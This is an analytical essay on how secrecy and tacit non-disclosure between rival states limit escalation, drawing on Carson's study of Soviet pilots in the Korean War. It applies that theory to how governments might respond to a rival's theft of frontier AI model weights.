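# Secrecy and tacit non-disclosure as escalation control between rival states, and its application to the theft of AI model weights

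## What it means for a state to keep a rival's hostile act quiet

A government that discovers a rival's attack, spying or theft has to decide what to say about it as well as what to do. Sometimes it says nothing in public, and neither does the rival. Scholars of international relations have studied these silences mostly in wars. One explanation, developed by the political scientist Austin Carson, is that silence helps keep a conflict small by sparing leaders public demands to retaliate.

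The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose the American government learns that a rival state has copied the weights of a leading American model. Saying nothing might avoid a crisis, or it might change very little, because the officials who know about the theft will respond to it whether or not voters hear of it. The effect depends on who knows, who is keeping quiet, what the thief does with the copy, and which response one is worried about.

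### Terms

Escalation is a rise in the intensity, scope or openness of a conflict beyond its existing limits. The definition includes openness because leaders can find it harder to back down once both sides have spoken publicly. Not every response is an escalation. For example, a government that answered a quiet theft with an equally quiet theft of similar size would stay within the existing limits.

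An act is covert if its sponsor does not publicly admit its role, whether or not others know of that role. Some political scientists call an act covert only if most observers also cannot tell who was responsible. The wider meaning suits model theft better because news of a theft might reach a company's security staff, then an intelligence agency, then a newspaper, while the thief's official position stays the same.

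Attribution means deciding who committed an act, and it stays private until the government makes its conclusion public. A government may also say nothing because it has not reached a conclusion. Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* describes a breach of a system that the CIA and at least two other American agencies used to analyse publicly available information. Some early signs pointed towards China, including the apparent use of a hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released publicly. But anyone could have used that tool, and investigators had not established who was responsible. The CIA declined to comment, so an outsider cannot tell whether it was withholding a conclusion or did not have one.

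Non-acknowledgment means refusing to confirm an act officially, even when people know about it. An open secret is a widely known act that the responsible state does not acknowledge.

### Who knows

Knowledge of a hostile act can stand in four ways:

- Only the perpetrator knows. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945. British and American investigators did not identify him until 1949.
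- Both governments know, but their publics do not. Soviet pilots fought American pilots during the Korean War, and neither government told its public.
- The public knows, but nobody admits it. Newspapers reported widely on American drone strikes in Pakistan during the years when the United States refused to acknowledge the campaign.
- The perpetrator admits the act. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and announced that it had done so.

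Cases can fall between these. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023, China acknowledged owning the balloon but denied that it was for spying.

Even when both governments know about a hostile act, the perpetrator may not realise that the victim has found out. Silence can signal the victim's intentions only if the perpetrator knows that the victim is choosing to stay quiet. If American investigators discover a theft that the thief believes went unnoticed, the thief can infer nothing from American silence about what the United States intends.

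The theft of model weights involves a company as well as the rival states. Engineers at the AI developer might notice the theft first and keep it from their own government, which then could not decide whether to keep it quiet. Or an intelligence agency might learn of the theft from its sources abroad and hesitate to tell the developer. "The victim knows" can therefore mean that the company knows, that the government knows, or that both do.

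### Whose silence

People often use "secrecy" for three kinds of behaviour that have different causes and probably different effects.

One form of secrecy is the perpetrator's denial. In 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia began to fight alongside separatists in eastern Ukraine. The Kremlin denied their presence for more than a year, although outside observers quickly identified them. Ukraine openly accused Russia rather than keeping the secret.

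Non-disclosure by the victim occurs when a government knows about a rival's hostile act and does not tell its public. It may stay quiet to avoid hawkish pressure, meaning demands from the public, legislators or elites for a harder response than the leader wants. It may also want to protect the source of its information or avoid embarrassment.

In the Korean case, both sides stayed silent. This is called tacit collusion, in which rivals keep the same secret without an agreement because each gains from it. Each government must have some idea that the other knows and is also choosing to stay silent, so two governments that merely happen to be quiet are not colluding.

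A denial reaches people who have already heard about the attack, so at most it changes how they interpret it or whom they blame. Non-disclosure keeps the public from learning of the attack at all. Evidence on whether denials calm the public would therefore not show whether non-disclosure does.

### What a thief gets

RAND, an American research organisation, defined weights in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. During training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve. Weights differ from most of what states have taken from each other by force because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The victim still has the model, so it may not notice the theft.

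Model weights are attractive to thieves largely because they are expensive to produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than models whose weights anyone can download. A thief could also run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards safe deployment.

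80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. By that measure, a Chinese laboratory that copied the newest American release would gain about half a year. It would gain more from an unreleased model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make race dynamics worse, but years seems too high for a model already on the market.

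Half a year may understate the gap between what the two countries can do on their own. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, Chinese developers would be further behind without this extraction, and a copy of a model's weights would be worth more to a laboratory that could no longer rely on it.

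A thief who copies a model's weights also does not get the developer's staff or their future ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat modern AI capabilities as largely the product of computing power, data and algorithms. A developer combines these to produce the weights. The weights can reveal some of the algorithmic techniques behind them, but much of the know-how is in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

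A state that steals a model's weights doesn't get chips either. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Running a stolen model for a few hundred researchers takes far less computing power than serving it to millions of customers or training its successor, so the shortage would limit the first use much less than the other two.

The stolen copy also becomes easier to match over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate still held, a developer could match the stolen model a year later with about 35 per cent of the original computing power (2 to the power of −12/8). A thief who had closed the gap would therefore need to steal again or be able to build the next model to stay level.

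### Three uses of a stolen model

What the thief does next affects both the harm and the chance that anyone notices. Three cases cover most of the range.

In case A, the thief stores the copy and studies it. Its engineers can work out the model's architecture and perhaps some of the methods used to build it. Few people need to know, and the work doesn't have to produce anything that outsiders could see.

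In case B, the thief uses the copy internally to speed up its own research, for example by having it write code or help design experiments. An unreleased model would be especially valuable, since the thief could not pay for access to it. Outsiders might see only that a rival laboratory was improving faster than expected, which has many possible explanations.

In case C, the thief deploys the model visibly, for example by selling access, publishing the weights, or using the model in operations that others can observe. Selling access looks like a poor reason to steal, because the original developer would probably have more hardware and could charge less. Selling access would also let the developer examine the service for signs of its own model.

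Case A can last for years with only the perpetrator aware of it. Case C tends to turn a secret into an open secret. A theft can also move from case A to case C, and a government that said nothing during case A would then have to decide again whether to speak, and would have to explain its earlier silence.

### Retaliation and racing

Retaliation means punishing the thief for the theft, for example with sanctions, criminal charges or a cyberattack. Racing means developing AI faster and less cautiously because of what a rival has or may soon have. A government could therefore retaliate for a theft that gave the thief nothing useful, or race against a rival that had built its model honestly.

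A state can also publicize a hostile act without retaliating. A recent American example involves distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without copying its weights. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI over industrial-scale distillation of American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Yet The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that American officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. They were considering a rule requiring American firms to disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because new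 restrictions could anger industry or Beijing.

So a government can accuse a rival in public and still hold back. It is less clear how far this applies to weight theft, because distillation yields only an imitation of a model, which officials may find easier to tolerate than the theft of the model itself.

Keeping a theft of model weights secret might restrain retaliation but do nothing to slow the race to develop AI. An official who learns of the theft in a classified briefing can still press developers to move faster without telling anyone why. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. To someone who shares that view, a theft worth half a year would immediately remove most of the lead, whether or not the public knew about it.

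### Known thefts of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters story on letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent to AI companies on 30 September 2026, reported that there were few known cases. The two reports are compatible, since a suspected theft or a leak may be known about without being confirmed and publicly documented.

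The closest later incident seems to be a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, though it is not a case of a state taking a finished frontier model. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that an early October intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts. The affected material may well include weights of some kind. Fireworks linked the intrusion to cybercriminals, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) described the group as financially motivated.

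Spying on AI companies is better documented than the loss of weights. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation from December, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. The investigation found that foreign spies, including those from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states, were targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that technology companies had been "quietly grappling" with the problem.

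Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a stronger claim. He says in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* that he is 90 per cent sure Chinese spies are already inside both companies. His estimate has not been independently confirmed, and even if he is right, the spies may not have taken any weights.

The short list of known thefts is hard to interpret because one would expect it whether no state had managed to steal a frontier model, a state had stolen one without anyone noticing, or the victim had noticed and kept quiet. The House Homeland Security Committee report has a classified annex, so some of what its investigators learned about Chinese AI is not public.

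## How secrecy is supposed to limit escalation

In several wars of the last century, governments that caught an enemy breaking the limits of the conflict kept it secret, even though publicity could have embarrassed the enemy and won over allies. Austin Carson explains why in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and extends the explanation to other wars in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that silence spares leaders public demands to retaliate and also lets the enemy see that they want the war to stay small.

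### Three decisions about one secret

Suppose two major powers support opposite sides in a civil war in a third country, and one decides to send pilots. It can send them openly, or dress them in the local army's uniforms and deny that they are there. In *Secret Wars*, Carson calls the second option a covert intervention, a term used only for military aid that includes some personnel.

The rival power then finds out. Carson thinks major powers nearly always do, because it is hard to keep forces abroad for months without leaving traces and because major powers spend heavily on intelligence. The rival may not know how many pilots there are, but it can usually work out who sent them. It has to choose between exposing the intervention and colluding to keep it secret. Exposure includes publishing evidence and confirming a story that a newspaper has already printed, so a rival that wants to collude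 has to keep its evidence private and deny or ignore what others report.

Journalists may later reveal the pilots anyway. The intervening power then has to decide whether to admit sending them or keep denying it.

Carson argues that fear of a much larger war can explain hiding the pilots, keeping the enemy's secret, and denying what the newspapers have printed. He judged that this explanation fitted both the outcome and the leaders' reasoning in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied.

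### Why older explanations fall short

Political scientists had mostly explained wartime secrecy in two other ways. One is operational advantage, where a state hides its troops, weapons and plans so that the enemy can't prepare for them. Carson's example is China's entry into the Korean War. James Fearon generalized this idea in 1995, arguing that enemies have strong incentives to mislead each other about their strength and resolve, and that wars can start because this deception leaves both sides too confident of winning.

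The other explanation is that leaders hide their actions from doves at home. A president who wants to fight more than the voters do can avoid the argument by acting in secret. Carson's example is the American intervention in Vietnam.

Both explanations give the intervening power a good reason to hide its pilots, but neither gives the rival much reason to help. The rival would gain by exposing the pilots, either by removing the advantage of surprise or by stirring up the antiwar public they were being hidden from. The explanations also don't easily account for denials that continue after newspapers have printed the story, when the enemy and the voters both know.

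A government may have other reasons to keep an enemy's secret. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, suggests that a government which complains about an intervention and then does little about it may only reveal its own weakness. The review adds that news of enemy pilots could frighten the government's own voters into opposing the war. That would be a dovish motive for protecting an enemy's secret, and the usual dovish explanation doesn't include it. Carson accepts that several motives can operate in the same war, and he doesn't claim to have found the "master cause" of wartime secrecy. A rival's silence is therefore weak evidence for his theory unless records show why it kept silent.

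In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Goddard (2020) introduced reviews of the book by three political scientists, along with Carson's replies. One reviewer, John Schuessler, had written about American presidents who misled a reluctant public on the way to war. He asked what picture of democracy results if leaders use secrecy to get around both doves and hawks. Carson answered that secrecy is like a Swiss army knife, useful for many political problems, and he liked Schuessler's suggestion that timing matters. Leaders may have to persuade a reluctant public before a war, then hold back a public that wants to fight harder once it has begun.

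Public pressure can push a leader toward escalation or restraint, so its direction has to be checked in each case. If voters are more cautious than their leader, secrecy removes a restraint, and she may do more in secret than she could openly.

### Keeping provocations from hawks

Suppose the rival's aircraft shoot down some of the hidden pilots, and the pilots kill some of the rival's airmen. If both publics knew, newspapers and opposition politicians on each side might demand revenge. One leader might give in and bomb the pilots' home bases, and the other would then face louder demands. Both leaders might have preferred to stop after the first fight, but stopping would have looked weak.

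If both governments keep the fighting quiet, neither public has a new reason to demand a response. Each leader can accept the loss or respond just as secretly, and can settle the war later without explaining why the deaths went unavenged. The intervening power's secrecy therefore helps the rival's leader as well as its own. Carson thinks this also holds for dictators, since they can face similar pressure from the elites around them.

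Secrecy limits escalation only if the leader is more cautious than the people she is hiding the attack from. If a president learns of the attack from her intelligence chief and wants revenge herself, the public's ignorance will not restrain her.

Carson assumes that leaders want to avoid large-scale escalation, by which he means a war that spreads across a region or further, or one in which major powers openly fight each other on a large scale. A leader could therefore intensify a conflict by stepping up her hidden attacks and still be behaving as Carson expects.

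#### If a big war would ruin everyone, why is it hard to avoid?

Schuessler found a tension in Carson's argument. It requires large-scale escalation to be so destructive that every major power wants to avoid it, but also likely enough that leaders shape their policies around preventing it. If everyone knows that a big war would be a disaster, hawks should struggle to win support, and enemies should easily convince each other that they want to avoid one.

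Carson replied by distinguishing intended escalation from inadvertent escalation. A large war can start without anyone choosing it, because each side may take a step that seems like a reasonable answer to the other's last step, until neither can easily stop. Later work on nuclear strategy makes a similar assumption. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* formally models a conventional war that can escalate to a nuclear exchange by accident, which makes the war worse for everyone involved.

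That explains how a war nobody wants could still happen, but not why hawks would remain popular when their advice is so dangerous. Carson assumes that people who call for retaliation may care less than leaders do about the risk of a larger war. This seems plausible, because an opposition politician can look tough without having to manage the consequences, but it could be wrong in a particular country or crisis.

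#### Audience costs and private threats

Publicity can trap a leader through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), in *Spies in a Barrel*, summarise the usual argument, which goes back to Schelling and Fearon, that leaders make demands in public because this makes it harder for them to back down, and so makes their threats more believable.

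Suppose a leader would lose 10 points by fighting and 4 by backing down. She would back down, and an enemy who knew that would ignore her threats. Now suppose she makes the threat on television, and voters would punish a retreat with a further loss of 8. She would then lose 12 by backing down, so she would rather fight. This makes her threat believable, but she can no longer back down and lose only 4.

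Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, added that the leader receiving the threat has a domestic audience too. Suppose the target would also lose 10 by fighting, but only 6 by giving in privately. It would then give in to a believable private threat. If giving in publicly adds a humiliation worth 5, the loss from giving in rises to 11 and the target fights instead. Making the threat public therefore pushes both leaders towards a war neither wanted. Kurizaki's model shows that a private threat can work as well as a public one, even though it is less credible, because the target can give in without being humiliated at home.

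Carson's argument resembles Kurizaki's but concerns provocations rather than threats. A leader whose airmen have just died may have made no promise that voters could punish her for breaking. In that case, the pressure to retaliate has to come from voters' anger about the attack, or from a belief that a strong leader would hit back. Evidence that voters punish broken promises therefore supports Carson's mechanism only indirectly.

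#### The leader who seems to be doing nothing

Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, argued that silence also carries political risks at home. If the public wants a firm response and sees none, the leader may look weak or incompetent. If the secret then leaks, voters may decide that the leader evaded checks and balances, even if they would have supported the policy. Weeks thinks Carson overestimates how much leaders care about the national interest relative to keeping their jobs. She thinks his account is more realistic for autocracies, where the insiders whose support matters already know what the leader is doing.

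She also noticed that Carson's cases include few covert interventions by democracies. When the United States intervened covertly in Korea and Laos, it was also fighting openly in the same wider conflict, which let its presidents look tough in public. The one large exception was American aid to the Afghan resistance from 1980, when a war-weary public was unlikely to push for more.

Carson agreed that leaders' incentives are more complicated than his theory allows, and that he had not examined the danger of seeming passive in depth. But he doubted that a leader could often save her career by starting a regional or global war. A leader worried about her political survival might make loud threats or take small steps while avoiding a large war.

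He also suggested two ways to limit the damage. A leader can combine a restrained public response with riskier hidden action, as Lyndon Johnson did when he fought openly in North and South Vietnam and covertly in Laos. A leader can also tell hawkish legislators about a secret response in a closed briefing, so they know the government is doing more than it appears to be.

To show legislators in a closed briefing that she has answered an attack, however, the leader has to tell them about the attack. Some of the hawks she wanted to hide it from will then know, and she has to hope that her secret response satisfies them.

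### Showing the enemy that one wants limits

Leaders who want to keep a war small have to convince each other that they do. Promises may not help much, since each side has reasons to deceive the other. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued that enemies can instead bargain tacitly, through actions the other side can interpret. They tend to settle on limits that both find obvious, such as a river, a border or a ban on one kind of weapon, because these are easy to agree on without talking. But if one side openly crosses a limit, the other may conclude that it no longer holds.

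Carson thinks a hidden crossing means something different from an open one, and he draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman to explain why. Goffman compared social life to a theatre. A waiter is polite in the dining room (the front stage), but in the kitchen (the backstage) he may complain about the customers. The other waiters don't repeat what they hear, because they all need the dinner to go smoothly. Winter-Levy (2019) points out in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* that for Goffman this applied even to rivals, who share an interest in preserving the basic rules under which they compete.

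Carson compares a limited war to a play. The front stage is what every audience can see, including domestic hawks, the audience that worries him most. The backstage is what the two enemies can see but the public usually can't. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, he describes the enemy as a kind of co-star. This form of secrecy is unusual because it works partly because the enemy knows what is happening.

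The Hudson Institute review lists the drawbacks of hiding an intervention: smaller forces, less suitable weapons, clumsier supply lines, and the loss of any credit for standing by an ally. An enemy that discovers the hidden pilots can infer that the intervening power probably cares about winning, because it sent them, but also about keeping the war small, because it accepted these drawbacks to hide them. Carson calls this a mix of moderate resolve and moderate restraint.

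The rival can signal restraint in return by staying silent. It gives up a chance to embarrass its enemy but avoids putting itself under pressure to respond. Exposing the pilots would send the opposite message. Carson told E-International Relations that a government that publicises a breach of well-known limits suggests that it doesn't care much about them.

However, the rival's silence is harder to interpret than the hidden pilots. Supplying an air force in disguise takes months of visible effort, while staying silent takes very little, and a government may do it for many reasons. The intervening power has to guess the reason, and it will probably guess better if the two governments have been through similar episodes before.

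#### Why would anyone believe a secret signal?

In their 2017 article *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo set out to show that secret signals can have value, contrary to the view that threats need publicity to be credible. They asked how a government can understand a message that nobody states openly, and why it should believe that message.

On understanding, they argue that states share a "communicative grammar" for covert activity. Presumably a government that has run covert programmes of its own knows how much effort a given operation takes, and can recognise a large increase in someone else's. On belief, O’Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, identifies three sources of credibility in their account:

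- **Sunk costs.** The money and equipment that a state spends on a secret operation are gone whether or not anyone admits to spending them.
- **The risk of a stronger response.** By acting at all, the state accepts some danger that its enemy will escalate.
- **Domestic risk.** A leader who acts secretly despite opposition at home is risking a scandal, which suggests that she is determined.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo illustrated these with Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

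O'Rourke was largely persuaded but objected that covert action, though it involves all three of these costs, usually involves less of each than open action would, so an enemy might see it as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the enemy compares covert action with whatever else the leader could realistically have done. If open intervention was out of the question, the alternative was diplomacy or doing nothing, and covert action looks bold by comparison.

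O'Rourke replied that open intervention was often possible. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In some covert cases, especially those aimed at the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, American leaders feared a world war. But she concluded that in most, including Guatemala in 1954, they didn't care enough to send troops.

Her objection weakens the claim about resolve more than the claim about restraint. An enemy that sees covert action as half-hearted will probably also think that the sponsor doesn't want a big war, which is the part of the message that matters for limiting escalation. But the enemy may also mistake restraint for weakness and decide that it can provoke the sponsor further without much risk.

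Some evidence suggests that governments take private messages seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963. Soviet actions had the most influence on how the White House judged Soviet resolve, but private statements had more influence than public ones, which were noisier. This counts against the view that only public signals are informative. It is weaker evidence about silence, because a government that says nothing leaves its rival to infer what a private statement would have made explicit.

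Carson thinks governments see quiet responses as a sign of restraint. In his reply to the reviewers, he pointed to exchanges between Iran and the United States in the year before June 2020. He wrote that covert reactions to provocations can look like attempts to calm things down, while open ones seem to invite a wider conflict. He added that this signalling can work whatever the public mood on either side. If so, silence could still help two governments whose voters are indifferent or dovish, though only by signalling restraint, which is one of its two supposed benefits.

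### Why deny what everyone knows?

Once a newspaper has published photographs of the hidden pilots, their existence is an open secret. The intervening power can no longer keep hawks from hearing about them, but Carson argues that it still gains by refusing to admit anything, because it signals again that it wants the war to stay limited. He accepts that wide press coverage makes secrecy less effective at controlling escalation, but he doesn't think it makes secrecy useless.

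Press coverage can even help with the problem Weeks raised. The press widely reported American aid to the Afghan resistance during Ronald Reagan's presidency, and Carson thinks the reports reassured hawks that the president was doing something.

Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, asked why such a thin pretense should matter when everyone knows that everyone else is pretending. People often agree to ignore something obvious, and a politician's supporters may forgive a scandal as long as she denies it. Reiter also thought that the conventions needed explaining. The label "volunteers" has covered cases ranging from individuals who joined a foreign army on their own to the huge regular force that China sent into Korea, and governments somehow learned which of these they could pretend not to notice.

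Carson agreed that the psychology needed more work and suggested experiments on how elites and the public react to open secrets. His reply is reasonable but leaves the question unanswered. Winter-Levy, drawing on the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, mentions one concrete difference between knowing and acknowledging. If a state never admits what it did, its conduct can't count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law, so an admission can create a precedent that a leak doesn't. This gives governments a reason to avoid admissions, though it has little to do with angry voters.

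Denial may also limit escalation for a simpler political reason. As long as the other side denies the act, a leader who wants to do nothing can tell hawks that the facts are disputed. Experiments could test whether voters accept this, and the answer may depend on how obvious the lie is.

### Which conflicts the theory covers

Carson's theory covers ongoing local wars that involve major powers but have not yet grown into large wars. He told E-International Relations that it does not cover isolated American raids into Pakistan, drone strikes in Yemen or the secret transfer of terrorism suspects between countries. It also excludes covert action in peacetime, which he said often has other motives. He had in mind sustained campaigns in wars that could plausibly draw in more great powers.

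He is more willing to extend the underlying logic. In the same interview, he suggested that it might apply to civil wars, and to trade disputes in which two governments keep quiet about each other's violations to avoid losing control of the dispute. He offered these as ideas for research and had not tested them.

Schuessler thought the theory applied to fewer cases than Carson acknowledged. He argued that a major power hides its part in a distant war because it cares enough to get involved but could tolerate losing. A power that could not tolerate losing may prefer a larger war to defeat. He therefore expected the theory to fail in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

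Carson's distinction between intended and accidental escalation doesn't really answer this. A leader who fears an accident has a reason to keep things quiet, but one who believes she is about to lose something vital may escalate on purpose. The Hudson Institute review makes the related point that no government intervenes in a war to keep it limited. Governments have other goals, and the desire for limits matters only when strong enough to compete with them.

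Reiter also noted that small forces are easier to hide than large ones. In late 1950 China wanted to drive American troops out of Korea, and no force small enough to keep secret could have done that. The theory therefore applies most easily to acts a state can carry out on a small scale.

### When a rival keeps the secret

In those wars, Carson expects a rival to collude when two conditions hold. First, the risk of escalation must be severe. He considers it higher when major powers might fight each other directly, or when an intervention would extend the war into new territory. Second, other parties must keep quiet too. If an ally, a local government or a journalist will publish the story anyway, the rival gives up its propaganda advantage by staying silent and gets little in return.

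Weeks had doubts about both conditions. Leaders partly create the risk of escalation by choosing to widen a war. Autocrats may be more willing to take such risks and also better at keeping secrets. If so, autocracy might explain any link between dangerous interventions and secrecy. Carson replied that a leader doesn't control the risk alone, because enemies and outside powers affect it too. He also pointed out that leaders as different as Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman used covert intervention.

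Her doubt about the second condition seems harder to answer. Predicting whether one country will stay silent requires knowing whether the others will, and Carson doesn't explain what leads them all to do so. More parties can also now reveal a secret. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators expose covert activity that once only governments could have discovered. When the research group Bellingcat identified the Russian agents who had travelled to Britain to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, British officials reportedly learned of several of its disclosures shortly before the public did. A government in that position can't keep the secret by refusing to comment.

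The rival may also stop colluding if the hidden act becomes too damaging. Bin Oslan and Johnson draw on Carson's article on Korea for the idea that a state exposes covert activity once that activity substantially changes the strategic situation. They use a formal model to apply this idea to peacetime spying.

In the model, each of two states has a spy chief and a leader. In every round, each spy chief chooses how aggressively to spy, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that the other state discovers the operation. A leader who discovers spying can tolerate it, which preserves good relations and lets her own spies continue, or shut it down, which ends the game for everyone. If the spy chiefs are cautious enough and the relationship is valuable enough, both leaders tolerate some spying and say nothing about it.

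Bin Oslan and Johnson conclude that states with more reasons to be friends are more likely to keep each other's secrets. Carson's argument is about enemies, but in both accounts silence depends on how much the two sides would lose if they fell out openly. In Carson's wars they would lose control of the fighting, and in peacetime they would lose trade and cooperation. Rivals who have little cooperation to protect and don't expect a quarrel to become a war would therefore have much less reason to stay quiet.

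## The evidence from covert fighting in wars

Carson tested his theory on 16 interventions in four wars: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. He added a short study of Iranian weapons in Iraq. In Korea, the most striking case, Soviet and American airmen fought each other for more than two years while both governments kept quiet about it.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

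North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend it. When that force pushed into North Korea in the autumn, China prepared to send its army and asked the Soviet Union for air cover. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), Stalin had once promised Mao that Soviet forces would handle the air war, but by October he had changed his mind because he feared giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. He also pulled Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions in case they were captured. He still agreed to limited air support, and in November Soviet pilots in MiG-15 jets began flying combat patrols from Chinese bases near the Korean border.

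The Soviet commitment grew. In Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, some flying and others manning anti-aircraft guns, and writes that they took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft. The US Air Force acknowledged losing only 139 in air combat. The Soviet figure may include aircraft shot down by gunners, but Air & Space Forces Magazine still calls the Soviet claims grossly exaggerated.

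The Soviets disguised all this by painting North Korean markings on their jets and dressing the pilots in North Korean uniforms. The pilots were supposed to speak Korean over the radio, and carried a small tablet with common messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?*, a review of Carson's book, says the language was Chinese. It quotes a veteran who remembered that the system worked until the first real fight, when the pilots forgot everything except how to swear.

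Their orders also kept them over communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, so that a pilot who bailed out would not be captured. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), a US Army master's thesis, adds that they could not fly south of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, which put them at a tactical disadvantage. In May 1951 a Soviet lieutenant, Yevgeny Stelmakh, ejected over UN-held territory and shot himself to avoid capture.

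Later in the war the disguises lapsed and Soviet jets often flew with Soviet markings, but the pilots were still under restrictions meant to prevent their capture. The Soviets seem to have cared less about fooling American pilots than about denying the United States a prisoner it could show to the world.

### What Washington knew

In October 1950, American intelligence advised President Truman that the Soviets would probably not intervene directly, because their likely losses in Korea did not justify the risk of a world war. Soviet fighters entered combat the following month. Lineer, who worked from declassified files, could not establish when Washington confirmed their involvement, but thought it was most likely in late 1950 or early 1951.

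By 1952 American officials had little doubt that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War. In March the CIA (1952) noted that the Air Force believed the Soviet Union was probably directing the whole enemy air effort from Mukden, in Manchuria. In July the CIA (1952) reported that, according to an analysis of intercepted messages between pilots and ground controllers, Soviet pilots had flown about three quarters of the MiG-15s in combat from March to May, and Chinese pilots about a tenth. Winter-Levy cites a CIA figure of up to 30,000 Russians physically involved in the war.

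At the end of July the intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate, CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* (1952), which concluded that Soviet participation appeared so extensive that "a de facto air war exists over North Korea". Soviet participation stayed secret even though copies of the estimate went to the Office of the President and a dozen other recipients, including the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI and the Atomic Energy Commission.

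The estimate also gives some support to Carson's argument about signalling, because it shows that American analysts understood the Soviet limits well. They wrote that the Kremlin had tried to limit its own role and seemed to want to avoid a global war over Korea. They thought the Soviets almost certainly believed that they could send more aircraft "under methods presently employed" without seriously risking a wider war, but that flying over UN-held territory would be gravely dangerous.

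Secrecy's contribution to that understanding is less clear. The analysts didn't specify which of the methods then in use made the extra aircraft safe to send. A fighter that stays in the north and attacks bombers is less threatening than one that flies over the South, whether or not anyone admits who is flying it.

### Why Washington said nothing

Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, writes that American officials actively sought to keep the Soviet pilots' intervention secret. In Lineer's account, the Truman administration accused the Soviet Union of almost everything except fighting in the war.

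Some of what officials wrote fits the theory that they feared their own hawks. John Davies of the State Department expected the Soviets to be cautious because they knew they were "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy". Paul Nitze, who ran the department's policy planning staff, worried that hawkish voices would push the United States into further military operations in Korea, even though a wider war was not in its interest. Both men saw public anger as a possible cause of escalation, but neither remark records a decision to hide what American intelligence had found.

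Lineer tried to reconstruct that decision, supposing that officials could announce the Soviet role, do nothing, or conceal it. An announcement would have brought demands for a declaration of war on the Soviet Union, and doing nothing would have risked the same result if the news came out by accident. Concealment therefore offered the best chance of keeping the war limited. This reasoning is plausible, but Lineer is guessing at what officials might have said to each other, and the document he cites for the policy of concealment dates from November 1953, after the fighting had ended.

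American officials may also have had other motives for secrecy. The figures on Soviet pilots came from listening to enemy radio, and publishing them might have led the Soviets to change their procedures. The War on the Rocks review also quotes a State Department memo advising that the government leave itself free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war. An official who wanted to preserve that option of fighting had a reason to keep Congress out of the matter.

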